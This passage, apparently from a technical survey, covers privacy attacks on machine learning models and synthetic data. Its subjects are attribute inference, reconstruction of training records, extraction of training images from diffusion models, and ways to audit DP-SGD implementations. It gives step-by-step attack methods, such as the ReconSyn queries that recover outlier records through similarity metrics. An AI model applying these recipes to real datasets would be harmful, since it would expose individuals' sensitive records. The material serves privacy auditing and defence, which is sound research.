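| 50 | 24% | 47% | 46% |

An attacker with 5,000 records of their own did better by ignoring the model. When the attacker had only 50, using the model roughly doubled the share of correct picks, so a poorly informed attacker learned a lot about the population from it.

Training with DP made almost no difference to this, even though it cut the network's accuracy on new hospital records from 46% to 30%. Under DP, the attack was right for 49% of its picks among training patients and 48% among patients outside the training data. DP limits the gap between these two figures, which was already small without it. Jayaraman and Evans also removed from the training data the patients whom the white-box attack exposed most clearly, about 39 per run, and retrained without DP. About 23 of them were still exposed.

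These results only partly transfer to synthetic data. A classifier that predicts surgical procedures learns about ethnicity incidentally, while a generator has to learn how all the columns relate. An attacker can therefore use synthetic rows to impute the missing attribute without access to the model.

### Solving for a hidden column

One way to rule out imputation is to make the hidden field unpredictable. In *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) replace the hidden column with random bits before training the generator, so age, postcode and the other known fields don't help predict the bit. Guesses made without the release are right half the time, and any accuracy above 50% must come from the person's own record.

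The attack treats the hidden column as a set of unknowns in a system of equations, because this game has no pattern for a classifier trained on synthetic rows to learn. Suppose the table has only three patients, a woman in her 40s, a woman in her 70s and a man in his 40s. The synthetic data imply one case of hepatitis overall, one among women and one among people in their 40s. Only the woman in her 40s fits all three counts, so the attack infers that she has hepatitis.

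Real counts from synthetic data are noisy, so no solution fits them exactly. The attacker looks for the one with the smallest total error. In simplified form, this is

$$\min_{0\le t_i\le 1}\ \sum_{q}\Big|\sum_{i\in q}t_i-c_q\Big|,$$

where *q* runs over groups defined by the known fields, *c_q* is the number of people in the group who have the hidden value according to the synthetic data, and *t_i* is the attacker's guess for person *i*. A linear program solves this, and the attacker rounds each *t_i* to 0 or 1. The attacker has to know everyone's other fields, not just the target's.

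Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher report that the attack can be highly accurate on ordinary records as well as outliers. They also found that releasing more synthetic rows made the attack far more effective, presumably because more rows give more precise counts.

The linear program loses its advantage when the hidden field contains real data instead of random bits. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, re-tested it on yes-or-no fields in census and health data, averaging over many release methods. When the hidden field was income in a table of 1,000 people, the linear program reached a balanced accuracy of 63.3%, against 70.1% for a small neural network. Real incomes follow patterns that a classifier can learn, so the classifier gains from imputation, which was impossible with random bits. The linear program's lower score on real fields does not contradict its result on random ones, because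 the two experiments measure different things.

### Attacks on generators with DP

Golob and colleagues' study is the broadest comparison so far, covering fourteen attacks, thirteen release methods and five datasets. They score each attack by its balanced accuracy, averaged over all hidden fields. On a census table of 10,000 people, always guessing each field's most common value scored about 10%, because some fields have many possible values.

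The choice of attack mattered much less than the choice of generator. The three best attacks on any one release scored within three points of each other, while a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) ranged from 16% against MST at ε = 0.1 to 52% against cell suppression, an older method that drops rows with rare combinations of values and publishes the rest unchanged. The paper's own best attack, which adjusts the random forest's predictions so that the hidden fields fit together, averaged 28.2%, compared with 26.5% for the random forest alone.

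The choice of known fields also matters. Going from three known fields to six raised the random forest's score by 15.5 points, but adding four more raised it by only 2.7. An auditor who is wrong about what the attacker knows can therefore misjudge the risk.

Golob and colleagues varied ε from 0.1 to 1,000 for six DP generators that work from noisy statistics: MST, AIM, PrivBayes, PrivateGSD, PrivSyn and MWEM-PGM. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 improved the average of three attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points on the census data. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the average by between −0.9 and +3.4 points. They explain that beyond ε = 10 the noise is no longer the limiting factor. A generator that reproduces only certain pairs of columns cannot reveal a pattern among five columns, however precisely it measures the pairs. They say the plateau might not hold for generators trained with DP-SGD, which they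 did not test. Membership attacks on MST and PrivateGSD, however, keep improving up to ε = 1,000.

The experiment also included the held-out control. The data was a census dataset of 1,000 people, and the hidden field was whether a person's income was above or below a threshold. The attacker knew every other field. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of three attacks, where guessing scores 50%.

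| Release method | People in the training data | People kept out | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8% | 72.8% | +20.0 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model, no DP) | 86.4% | 72.9% | +13.5 |
| Synthpop (no DP) | 73.7% | 72.1% | +1.6 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9% | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9% | 58.9% | +1.0 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 53.5% | 53.6% | −0.1 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 60.6% | 59.8% | +0.8 |
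| PrivateGSD, ε = 1 | 56.5% | 54.4% | +2.1 |
| PrivateGSD, ε = 1,000 | 59.8% | 58.6% | +1.2 |

Synthpop and TabDDPM look equally risky for people outside the data (about 72% and 73%), but TabDDPM is much riskier for people in the data. This difference is visible only with the control.

None of the DP generators had an excess that was statistically distinguishable from zero. The excess was as small at ε = 1,000, where the guarantee rules out practically nothing, as at ε = 1. Synthpop, which has no guarantee, also had a small excess. These generators probably avoid memorising incomes because they fit simple statistics, whatever the noise, although Golob and colleagues credit DP with preventing memorisation at every ε they tried. The experiment cannot tell a strong guarantee from a weak one, so it is a poor substitute for an audit.

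The averages also hide differences in risk between people. In the table of 10,000 people, when TabDDPM made the data, the random forest did 3.4 times as well on the most unusual tenth of people as on the rest. For MST, the ratio was 1.0 at ε = 1 and 1.3 at ε = 1,000.

### What counts as harm

Researchers disagree about whether the same numbers show a privacy problem. In the hospital example, the insurer identified 79 of 100 ill patients who were never in the training data. Some researchers think the hospital has harmed those 79 people, while others think it has published a medical finding.

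Jayaraman and Evans judge inference from the point of view of the person whose attribute is guessed. Someone who loses their insurance because of a correct guess does not care whether it came from their own record or from other people's. *RAPID* (2026), which proposes a measure of attribute risk for individual records, also stresses that DP does not directly limit how accurate such guesses are. Golob and colleagues agree that an accurate inference harms people "whether or not they were in the data", and they recommend reporting accurate inferences alongside the excess.

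Ganev and De Cristofaro, by contrast, count only the disclosure of an individual's attributes, because preventing statistical inference would contradict the purpose of synthetic data. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, has argued that learning about a population is simply science. On this view, a reconstruction is a breach only if producing it requires information from the target's record.

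The disagreement is partly about remedies. If the risk comes from a person's own record, that person can avoid it by staying out of the data, and DP limits it for those who take part. If it comes from patterns in the population, staying out does not help, and the hospital can reduce the risk only by publishing less or restricting who sees the data. Jayaraman and Evans would also ask what was already public, because releasing a model adds no risk if an attacker could make the same inference without it. If the pattern was not public, the release can help a poorly informed attacker, as it did the attacker with 50 records. Comparing the attacker's performance with and without the release detects this harm, but the held-out control and retraining without the target miss it because it falls equally on people inside and outside the data.

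DP addresses only the narrowest of these questions, how much one person's record can change what an attacker infers about them. European data protection law may cover a broader one. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues report that the EU's advisory body on data protection defined inference risk in 2014 as the possibility of deducing an attribute "with significant probability" from other attributes. That wording does not mention whether the person's record contributed. The law also covers only information "relating to" a person, which lawyers read in several ways, including that the information describes the person or that its use affects them. Boudewijn and colleagues connect the held-out control to the first reading, under which an attack that succeeds just as often on outsiders reveals only population-level information. Under the second reading, a smoker whose insurer raises the premium might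 have a complaint even if the hospital never held their record.

For data that cover a whole population, Snoke concludes that someone has to decide which inferences are acceptable. The decision might depend on the size of the group an inference describes, the harm it could do, the vulnerability of the people concerned, or how much the hidden field varies within the group. A rule based on group size might allow a hospital to publish the rate of lung disease among heavy smokers but not among the four heavy smokers in one village. Snoke offers these as ideas, not recommendations, and says researchers and policymakers still have to develop standard guidance.

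## Experiments that rebuild training records

A reconstruction attack must produce a whole record, so its success depends heavily on what the attacker already has. Some experiments give the attacker every other training record and let them observe each training step. In others, the attacker is a member of the public who types captions into an image generator.

### One missing record

Balle and colleagues gave their attacker the finished model, the training algorithm and every training record except one. For simple models, this is enough to calculate the missing record exactly. Suppose the hospital fits a logistic regression that predicts readmission from age, length of stay and other fields. At the best fit, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so the missing patient's gradient is minus the sum of the others. The attacker can compute that sum, *v*. Her gradient is her prediction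 error multiplied by her list of input values *x*, and the first value in the list is always 1 because the model has a constant term. Dividing by the first entry of *v* therefore removes the unknown error:

$$x=\frac{v}{v_1}$$

This gives her age, length of stay and every other input. The attack requires no prior knowledge about her and works whether or not the model overfits.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network, the reconstructor, to learn the relationship from examples:

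1. Take a spare image similar to the target, add it to the known records and train a copy of the model.
2. Repeat this thousands of times with a different spare image each time.
3. Train the reconstructor to produce the added image from the copy's parameters.
4. Give it the parameters of the real model.

They attacked classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), with 1,000 target images for each. They scored each reconstruction by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its pixels and the target's. As a baseline, they used the error of the most similar image the attacker already had. The reconstructor's average error was 0.0089 on MNIST, against a baseline of 0.0232, and 0.0049 on CIFAR-10, against a baseline of 0.0291. It must therefore have drawn information about the targets from the models.

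The attack still worked when the attacker saw only the classifier's outputs instead of its parameters. But the attacker needed to know the model's random initial parameters. Without them, the errors were about three times the baseline, and training 5 million copies of the MNIST model did not help.

DP also stopped the attack on MNIST, even at values of ε too large to prevent membership inference, and the classifier lost almost no accuracy. Under strong privacy, the reconstructor still produced realistic digits, but they did not match the originals. A realistic image therefore has to be compared with the original before it counts as evidence of a leak.

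### Watching every training step

The reconstructor may have failed either because DP stopped it or because the attack was weak. To find out, Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker every noisy gradient from training, the access that the DP-SGD proof assumes. After subtracting the gradients of the known records, the attacker is left with the target's clipped gradient plus noise at each step.

Their first attack searches for an image whose gradients match these remainders. It did far better than the reconstructor at large ε, but it began to work only at ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

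The second attack starts with ten images, one of which is the target. At every step, the attacker computes each candidate's clipped gradient and takes its inner product with the remainder, which measures how well the two line up. The attacker then adds up each candidate's inner products over all steps. The target's total grows with every step, while the other totals stay near zero if their gradients point in unrelated directions. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest total.

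The test used a network pretrained on public images, with its last layer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with DP at δ = 0.00001. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and the limit on the attacker's success, which is calculated from the trade-off curve for Gaussian noise with a baseline of 10%. Without DP, the classifier reached 94% accuracy.

| ε | Limit on picking the right image out of ten | Classifier's accuracy |
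|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 62% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 91% |

The attack came very close to the limit at all three values. At ε = 10, an attacker with a shortlist of ten will usually be right, but an attacker with no candidates cannot recover the image. If the secret is one of the 10,000 possible four-digit numbers and appears in a photograph, the limit on the attacker's success rate at ε = 10 is about 4%.

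Small batches make the attack harder because the target is missing from most steps. The attacker can allow for this by adding up only the highest scores, one for each step in which the target should appear. In the experiment with ε fixed at 4, this attack succeeded about 15% of the time with the smallest batches and 32% with the largest, compared with limits of 20% and 35%. For ε below 10 and up to about 1,000 candidates, the gap between attack and limit stayed fairly small, so a better attack could not succeed much more often.

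### Querying a privacy metric

Some attackers don't know any real records but can draw synthetic data from a generator and run the provider's privacy check on any table they like. Ganev and De Cristofaro (*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, 2023) reviewed twelve companies that sell synthetic data. Five did not offer differential privacy and relied on checks of how similar the synthetic rows were to the real ones.

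The three common checks count exact copies of training records, measure the distance from synthetic rows to their nearest training records, and divide that distance by the distance to the second-nearest record. A table passes if, on average or at the 5th percentile, it is no closer to the training data than a held-out set of real records is. A table can pass even if it copies every outlier in the training data almost exactly, as long as it also contains enough copies of one harmless row to hide the outliers in these summary statistics.

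Scores that count exact matches between a synthetic table and the training data also leak information. To find out whether a 103-year-old woman was in the training data, an attacker submits a synthetic table for scoring twice, once without her row and once with it. If the number of exact matches goes up, her record was in the training data. This attack was always right against the five generators tested and took less than a second. Earlier attacks on the same target took up to 124 hours and mostly had an AUC below 0.66.

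Their reconstruction attack, ReconSyn, does not need a target record:

1. **Find the outliers.** Draw a large synthetic sample, group similar rows and keep the smallest groups.
2. **Measure distances.** Submit one candidate row together with, say, 100 copies of a common row whose distance is already known. The score then reveals the candidate's distance to its nearest real record, and a distance of zero confirms an exact match.
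3. **Repair near misses.** The distance is the number of fields that differ. Suppose a candidate is a 103-year-old woman with malaria and her distance is 1. If changing her age raises it to 2, the age was right. If changing her postcode does not raise it, the postcode was wrong, and the attacker tries others until the distance is zero.

The table shows the share of training outliers that the attack recovered from generators trained without DP. Adult and Census are tabular datasets of census records, and the MNIST figures after repair include images that differ from the original by one pixel.

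| Generator | Adult, before repair | Adult, after repair | Census, before repair | Census, after repair | MNIST, before repair | MNIST, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | 44% | 95% | 54% | 98% | 0% | 99% |
| MST | 5% | 90% | 84% | 99% | 0% | 97% |
| DPGAN | 2% | 78% | 15% | 82% | 0% | 97% |
| PATE-GAN | 2% | 81% | 37% | 83% | 0% | 97% |
| CTGAN | 0% | 80% | 74% | 90% | 0% | 80% |

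Ganev and De Cristofaro then trained four of the generators with DP, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, and still recovered more than 95% of the outliers. They ran this test only on a small version of Adult with about 100,000 possible rows, which makes searching easy, but the reason for the failure is general. Adding the 103-year-old's row to the synthetic data raises the number of exact matches with probability 1 if she is in the real data and probability 0 if she is not. DP would require 1 ≤ *e*^ε × 0 + δ, which is false for every ε unless δ is 1. The generator's own guarantee still holds, but the provider has also released the metric's results, which post-processing does not cover because they are computed from the real records.

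A control experiment confirmed that the leak came from the metrics. Ganev and De Cristofaro replaced the generators with two crude ones, one of which filled every column with random values. The attack still recovered about 79% of the training records, including all 192 outliers.

The provider could add DP noise to the scores, but each new table would then use up some of the privacy budget, so customers could no longer generate unlimited data. If the provider hid the scores, customers could not check its claims. Even a pass or fail result alone could, in principle, reveal approximate matches. In their 2026 paper on anonymity claims, Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors rely only on similarity metrics, and that the European Commission used such metrics to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

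The attack is much weaker without repeated queries. An attacker with one synthetic table and one set of scores recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the small version of Adult, and only 13% to 32% of their guesses were right. They recovered none in the larger datasets. A hospital that publishes a single table with its scores therefore takes a smaller risk than a company that lets customers test any table, although neither has a DP guarantee for the scores.

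### Copies from image generators

Image generators can leak whole training images. The best-known demonstration is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023). They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. New images normally differ from one another, so the attack flagged an image as memorised if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. Among the 175 million generated images, they found copies of 94 training images using a distance threshold, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109.

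Most of these images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual training images. Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced three of its 500 most unusual training images, and each of the three appeared only once in the data. Duplication therefore makes copying much more likely but isn't necessary for it.

They also trained 16 diffusion models on halves of CIFAR-10 and found copies of 1,280 training images among a million generated ones. They made this measurement with the training data in hand and could search it for matches. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists the captions, searchable training sets and multiple models that earlier extraction attacks relied on, and notes that a model without text prompts is harder to attack. In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a membership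 classifier to steer a diffusion model towards images that look like training data, and report extracting hundreds of images.

Image autoregressive models build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on ImageNet, about 1.28 million labelled photographs. They ran every training image through each model and kept the five in each class that it predicted best, 5,000 in all. They then gave the model the first part of each of these images and let it complete the rest. The largest model, VAR-d30, reproduced 698 training images, RAR-XXL reproduced 36 and MAR-H reproduced five. Smaller versions of these models reproduced none.

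These counts measure what the models memorised, but because the procedure starts from the training images, they don't show what an outsider could extract. The procedure is better suited to a developer's own checks. Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, found that intervening on the components most responsible for memorisation greatly reduced extraction with little loss of image quality. Such interventions may remove the copies that one attack finds, but they do not limit what another attack could find.

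### When a near-copy counts as a leak

Exact matching is a natural test for tables, but a generated photograph almost never matches its original pixel for pixel. Researchers instead count a match when the distance between the two images falls below a chosen threshold. For Stable Diffusion, Nasr and colleagues measured distance as the root-mean-square difference between pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and set the threshold at 0.15.

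The same method failed on CIFAR-10. Even at a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the "copies" were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many training images. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image but was not a copy, since it was about as close to many others. Another generated image was a copy, although it was slightly farther from its nearest training image, at 0.07. Almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away from it. The revised method therefore divided the distance to the nearest training image by the average distance to the 50 nearest, so that a match had to be unusually close for that kind of picture.

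A fixed distance threshold can also miss real copies. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", generated images that copy most, but not all, of a training image. Finding them requires searching the training data and masking the parts that vary. Newer systems still generated them, including some trained on deduplicated data.

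The best evidence that an attack recovers training images comes from also testing it on images the model was not trained on. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had diffusion models fill it in 5,000 times per image. The best results were much closer to the original when the image had been in the training data. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran their attack on ImageNet's validation images, which were not used in training, and got no copies. They needed this check because their attack gives the model part of each image, and a good generator might be able to fill in the rest of a simple picture without having trained on it.

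Comparing pixels is a poor way to identify patients in medical images, since chest X-rays of different people look much alike. *CheXGenBench* (2025) instead uses a neural network to estimate the probability that two X-rays show the same patient. It counts a synthetic image as re-identified if this probability passes a threshold for any training image. With many training images, some matches will occur by chance, so the re-identification rate is easier to interpret when compared with the rate for patients outside the training data.

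*Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (2026) includes such a control. One of its scores divides the synthetic images' average distance to the training images by their average distance to held-out images. A ratio below 1 suggests copying. An average can hide a few exact copies among thousands of harmless images, as it did in the similarity metrics, so the benchmark also flags individual images that are too close to a training image.

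Whether a copied detail harms anyone also depends on what it reveals. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) gives the example of an X-ray that shows a swallowed ring. Generating an X-ray with a ring is not a violation by itself, but generating the ring together with the original patient's anatomy is, because someone who knows about the ring could then pick out the image and learn what else it shows.

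### Image generators trained with DP

There is much less evidence about image generators trained with DP. Nasr and colleagues tried DP-SGD on their CIFAR-10 diffusion models, but training failed even at an ε of about 50. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) reported better results a month later.

*Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) tested models of human faces and medical images. DP-SGD weakened its attacks but severely damaged the generated images. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 100 images. At ε = 1, the accuracy of its four attacks fell to around 50%, the level of random guessing, and the model no longer produced look-alikes of its training images. These results are consistent with the privacy guarantee but are a weak test of it, since Gaussian noise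 at ε = 1 already limits attack accuracy to about 55%.

A developer also has to account for duplicates. If an image appears 100 times and the privacy unit is one copy, a guarantee of ε = 8 per copy becomes about ε = 800 for all 100, which is effectively no protection. The images that were easiest to extract from Stable Diffusion had roughly that many copies. Removing duplicates before training restores the ε = 8 guarantee for the image, but it is not a substitute for DP. When Nasr and colleagues removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained without DP, the number of extracted images fell only from 1,280 to 986.

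### Reconstruction and epsilon

A reconstruction attack can reveal a record the attacker has never seen, whereas a membership attack requires the attacker to have the record already. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the name Ann Graham Lotz, it produced a near-identical copy of a portrait of her from its training data. Recognisable people were the main subject of 58% of the images they extracted. The photographs were already online, but the same attack on a model of hospital scans could reveal a patient's scan, a harm that an ethics board can judge without knowing what ε means.

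A reconstruction can also disprove a privacy claim if the baseline κ is known. With δ = 0, the success rate is at most κ*e*^ε, so ε must be at least ln(success rate/κ). If an attacker recovered a random nine-digit patient number in 5% of training runs, ε would be at least 17.7. For photographs, κ is unknown because nobody knows how likely an attacker would be to produce the same image without the model. A count of 109 extracted images is strong evidence of copying, but it can't be converted into a value of ε.

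A failed reconstruction gives little information about ε. Balle and colleagues' reconstructor failed when the attacker did not know the classifier's starting parameters, even though the classifier had no DP guarantee. Models can also rank differently under extraction than under membership inference. Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted no images from VAR-d24, yet their membership attack identified 25% of its training images at an FPR of 1%. They extracted five images from MAR-H, although the membership attack identified only 3.4% of its training images.

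## Auditing DP-SGD and changes to it

A hospital that trains a neural generator with DP-SGD can test the training directly, which can detect leakage that a test of the synthetic rows would miss. Annamalai and colleagues got a tight audit of DPWGAN only with an attacker who inserted gradients during training. Developers often modify DP-SGD to save memory or gain accuracy, and the same kind of attacker is the best way to test those modified versions.

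### Three conditions in the proof

The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds only if clipping limits each record's influence, the noise is scaled to that limit, and the software draws batches the way the privacy accounting assumes. Many changes that look reasonable break one of these conditions.

**Clipping the average.** Keeping a separate gradient for each record takes a lot of memory, so a developer might average the batch first and clip once. The privacy proof assumes that one record in a batch of 256 can move the average by at most *C*/256. After the change, a record with a huge gradient can move the clipped average from one side of a ball of radius *C* to the other. That distance, 2*C*, is 512 times the shift the noise was scaled to hide.

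**Microbatching.** A milder version averages small groups of records and clips each group's average to *C*. Removing one patient can then reverse the direction of her group's clipped average, which changes the sum by 2*C* instead of *C*. If every record takes part in every step, this doubles μ, so a run with a stated μ of 1 (ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001) has an actual μ of 2 (ε of about 10). Filling the groups in order makes this worse, because removing her record shifts every later one and can change many groups.

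Batch normalisation lets one patient alter all 256 clipped gradients through the batch average. Her own gradient contributes up to *C* and each of the others can change by up to 2*C*, so their sum can change by up to 511*C*. The layer also stores running averages of the private records in the finished model, without noise. Normalising within each record avoids both problems.

**Load-balancing losses.** Some large models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to a few of them. Developers add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, usually calculated over the whole batch. One record then changes the penalty for all the others and can therefore change their gradients, as it can with batch normalisation.

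**Packing.** Language model developers join short texts into one long sequence to avoid wasting computation. Clipping then bounds each sequence's gradient, not each text's contribution. If a sequence holds notes on five patients, removing one note can change the sequence's clipped gradient by up to 2*C* and push later notes into different sequences. A patient with notes in three sequences contributes to three gradients. Packing only one patient's notes into each sequence, with one sequence per patient, limits each patient's contribution to *C*.

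### Planting a canary gradient

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested six attackers of increasing strength to find out how much each assumption in the proof matters. The weakest saw only the finished classifier's predictions on a randomly chosen record. On CIFAR-10, it measured an epsilon of 0.31 when the theoretical value was 4. Stronger attackers chose a malicious record, saw every intermediate model, or changed the malicious record at every step. The fifth inserted a gradient directly, in parameters that ordinary training barely moves. The sixth also chose the whole dataset, so that the other records had gradients of zero, and set the learning rate to zero. It measured 3.6 at a theoretical epsilon of 4, which shows that nobody can improve the proof much without restricting the attacker.

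That experiment needed 1,000 trained models and an absurd dataset. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, two years later, Nasr and colleagues got nearly tight results on ordinary data by treating every training step as an observation. The audit goes like this:

1. Choose a canary gradient that is zero everywhere except at one coordinate, where it equals *C*.
2. At each step, draw two batches, then clip, sum and add noise to both as usual. Add the canary to the second.
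3. Take the inner product of each noisy sum with the canary. After rescaling, the scores come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on 0 without the canary and on 1 with it.
4. Update the model with the first batch only, so that the canary does no damage.
5. Choose a threshold, count the errors over all steps and convert them into a μ for one step.
6. Combine the steps into a figure for the whole run.

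A large network has millions of coordinates, and the real gradients in a batch contribute almost nothing to any one of them, so only the noise hides the canary. If a record takes part in all *T* steps, the auditor multiplies the μ of one step by √*T* to get the μ of the whole run. With σ = 10, one step has a μ of 0.1 and 100 steps have a μ of 1. If batches are random, the auditor finds the noise level that matches the measured step and uses it in the usual privacy accounting.

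On CIFAR-10, the measured epsilons were 0.75, 3.4, 5.8 and 11.1 for theoretical values of 1, 4, 8 and 16. With the 2021 method, the measured epsilon was below 1 at a theoretical value of 8 on the same data. The audit roughly doubles the computation of a training run.

It can also find bugs. Nasr and colleagues planted three in code that claimed an ε of 1.27 for one step:

- **Clipping after averaging.** The audit measured an ε above 35. Older methods noticed a violation too, but their figures stayed below 10, which might suggest that some privacy was left.
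- **Repeated noise.** The random number generator had only 100 possible seeds, so only 100 noise vectors existed. The general formula missed this bug, while the calculation based on the Gaussian trade-off curve caught it. An official example for the JAX software library once contained a similar error.
- **Too little noise.** This can happen when several machines share a batch and each adds noise to its own average. The audit detected a true ε of 1.57, whereas the older methods missed even 2.17.

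They also trained models with clipping but no noise, because some people had suggested that clipping alone gives some privacy. Attacking only the finished models, they measured epsilons of 23 to 41. The highest epsilon they could have measured with that number of models was 44.

The step-by-step audit will probably miss a fault in the sampling, because the auditor decides when the canary enters a batch and assumes that the software samples real records correctly.

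More recent work needs even less computation or drops the second batch. Xiang and colleagues planted 10,000 one-coordinate canaries in a single run and made guesses about 5,000 of them. Their results were nearly tight with many canaries but weaker at low sampling rates. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) also projects each noisy gradient onto the canary's direction in a one-run audit. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) tests the evidence as it arrives, and exposed a non-private implementation before one training run had finished. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) combines sequential testing with planted canaries, and points out that a one-coordinate canary need not be the worst case.

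An auditor who can't modify the gradients can plant a record in the training data. In the 2023 experiments, the resulting bound was close to the theoretical epsilon for values below 10 on one network architecture and much looser on another. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) optimises the canary records for a one-run audit, and accounting for DP-SGD's clipping in the optimisation improved its bound at ε = 10.

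### Backpropagation clipping

In *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022) proposed clipping the inputs to each layer to a length *C*₁ and the error signal that travels back through the layer to a length *C*₂. This limits the length of a layer's gradient for one record to at most *C*₁*C*₂ without clipping the gradient itself. They reported 98.7% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits at ε = 0.07, far better than earlier private training.

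In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the published code with settings for which the claimed ε was 0.21 at δ = 0.00001. They treated training as a black box, using only the final models. Their canary was a mislabeled test digit with a small checkerboard in one corner. They picked it from 25 candidates by training 1,000 models on each, and used another 2,000 models to fix the threshold. The attack classified the canary as a member if the model's loss on it was below 2.64.

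They discarded all those models and trained 100,000 new ones with the canary and 100,000 without it. The attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it. These counts imply that ε was at least 2.79, more than ten times the claimed 0.21, using confidence limits that would fail by chance in fewer than one in ten billion audits. Training about 1,000 models, which takes eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

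The code divided by the batch size one time too many. Training software usually averages the loss over the batch, so each record's error signal arrives already divided by the batch size, here 4,096. The code clipped this small signal to *C*₂ but then divided the bound by 4,096 again when setting the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The measured 2.79 greatly understates the possible worst-case leakage, since the audit used one unusual digit and examined only finished models. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise.

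Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar mistakes, and they suggest a check that needs no attack. If *s* is the claimed limit on how much one record can change the sum, the sum over a batch of *B* records can't be longer than *Bs*. The faulty code failed this check. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) later audited an implementation that clips gradients already divided by the batch size. Its one-run method found the violation at every privacy level, while an earlier method found it only when the claimed epsilon was small.

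### Shuffled batches

Shuffling gives weaker protection than random sampling because every record appears exactly once per pass through the data (an epoch). Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* by comparing a table that contains the target with one that has a blank record in its place, with a gradient of zero.

The audits used three attackers. The first inserts only the target's gradient, as in the usual canary audit. The second also replaces the last record's gradient in all the other batches with the opposite of the canary. The third, and strongest, chooses every gradient.

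The opposite gradients help the attacker find the batch that held the target or the blank. Suppose an epoch has five batches. Ignoring the noise, the attacker's scores are −1, −1, +1, −1, −1 if the target was in the third batch, and −1, −1, 0, −1, −1 if the blank was there. The third batch stands out in both cases. With the target's gradient alone, the scores would be 0, 0, +1, 0, 0 for the target and all zeros for the blank, and the noise could produce a false peak in any batch. The attacker then computes how much more likely the whole list of scores is with the target than with the blank, summing over the possible batches.

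They then simulated 101 combinations of noise, batch size and training length from two published papers on private image classifiers and language models. One paper described training with shuffling but reported epsilons for independent sampling, and the other paper's code used a data loader that shuffles by default. The strongest attacker exceeded the stated epsilon in about two thirds of the combinations.

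| Setting | Batches per epoch | σ | Stated ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 11 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Image classifier, Places-365 | 440 | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Language model, SST-2 | 117 | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Language model, MNLI | 781 | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These figures come from a simplified mechanism that adds noise to numbers the attacker chose, so they show what the settings allow, not what the published models revealed. The gap also appeared in real training, where a small image classifier with batches of 100 and a stated epsilon of 1 had a measured epsilon of 3.46 against the attacker with opposite gradients. With batches of 1,000, the measured epsilon was 0.96, which is not a violation. The ordinary canary attacker never produced a measured epsilon above the stated one, so an auditor who used only that attacker would have passed every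 setting, even though the software did not do what the accounting assumed.

DP-SGD leaks more when the data is shuffled less thoroughly. Some software shuffles only within a small buffer. At a stated epsilon of 0.2, Annamalai and colleagues measured an epsilon of 1.12 with a buffer holding a tenth of the data, compared with 0.31 for a full shuffle. Splitting the table into batches first and then shuffling the batches gave 1.86. They found commands in that order in 290 public code files for ordinary training, compared with about 10,800 files with the right order. Only the strongest attacker could detect this mistake.

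The number of trained models affects what such an audit can show. With 1,000 models, the results violated the trade-off curve for independent sampling, which proves that the software doesn't sample independently. They did not contradict ε = 1, because a mechanism with a different curve might still satisfy it, and ruling out ε = 1 took 10,000 models.

### Attackers who see only the final model

The standard proof assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model, so developers who publish only the final model might hope that the true ε is much smaller.

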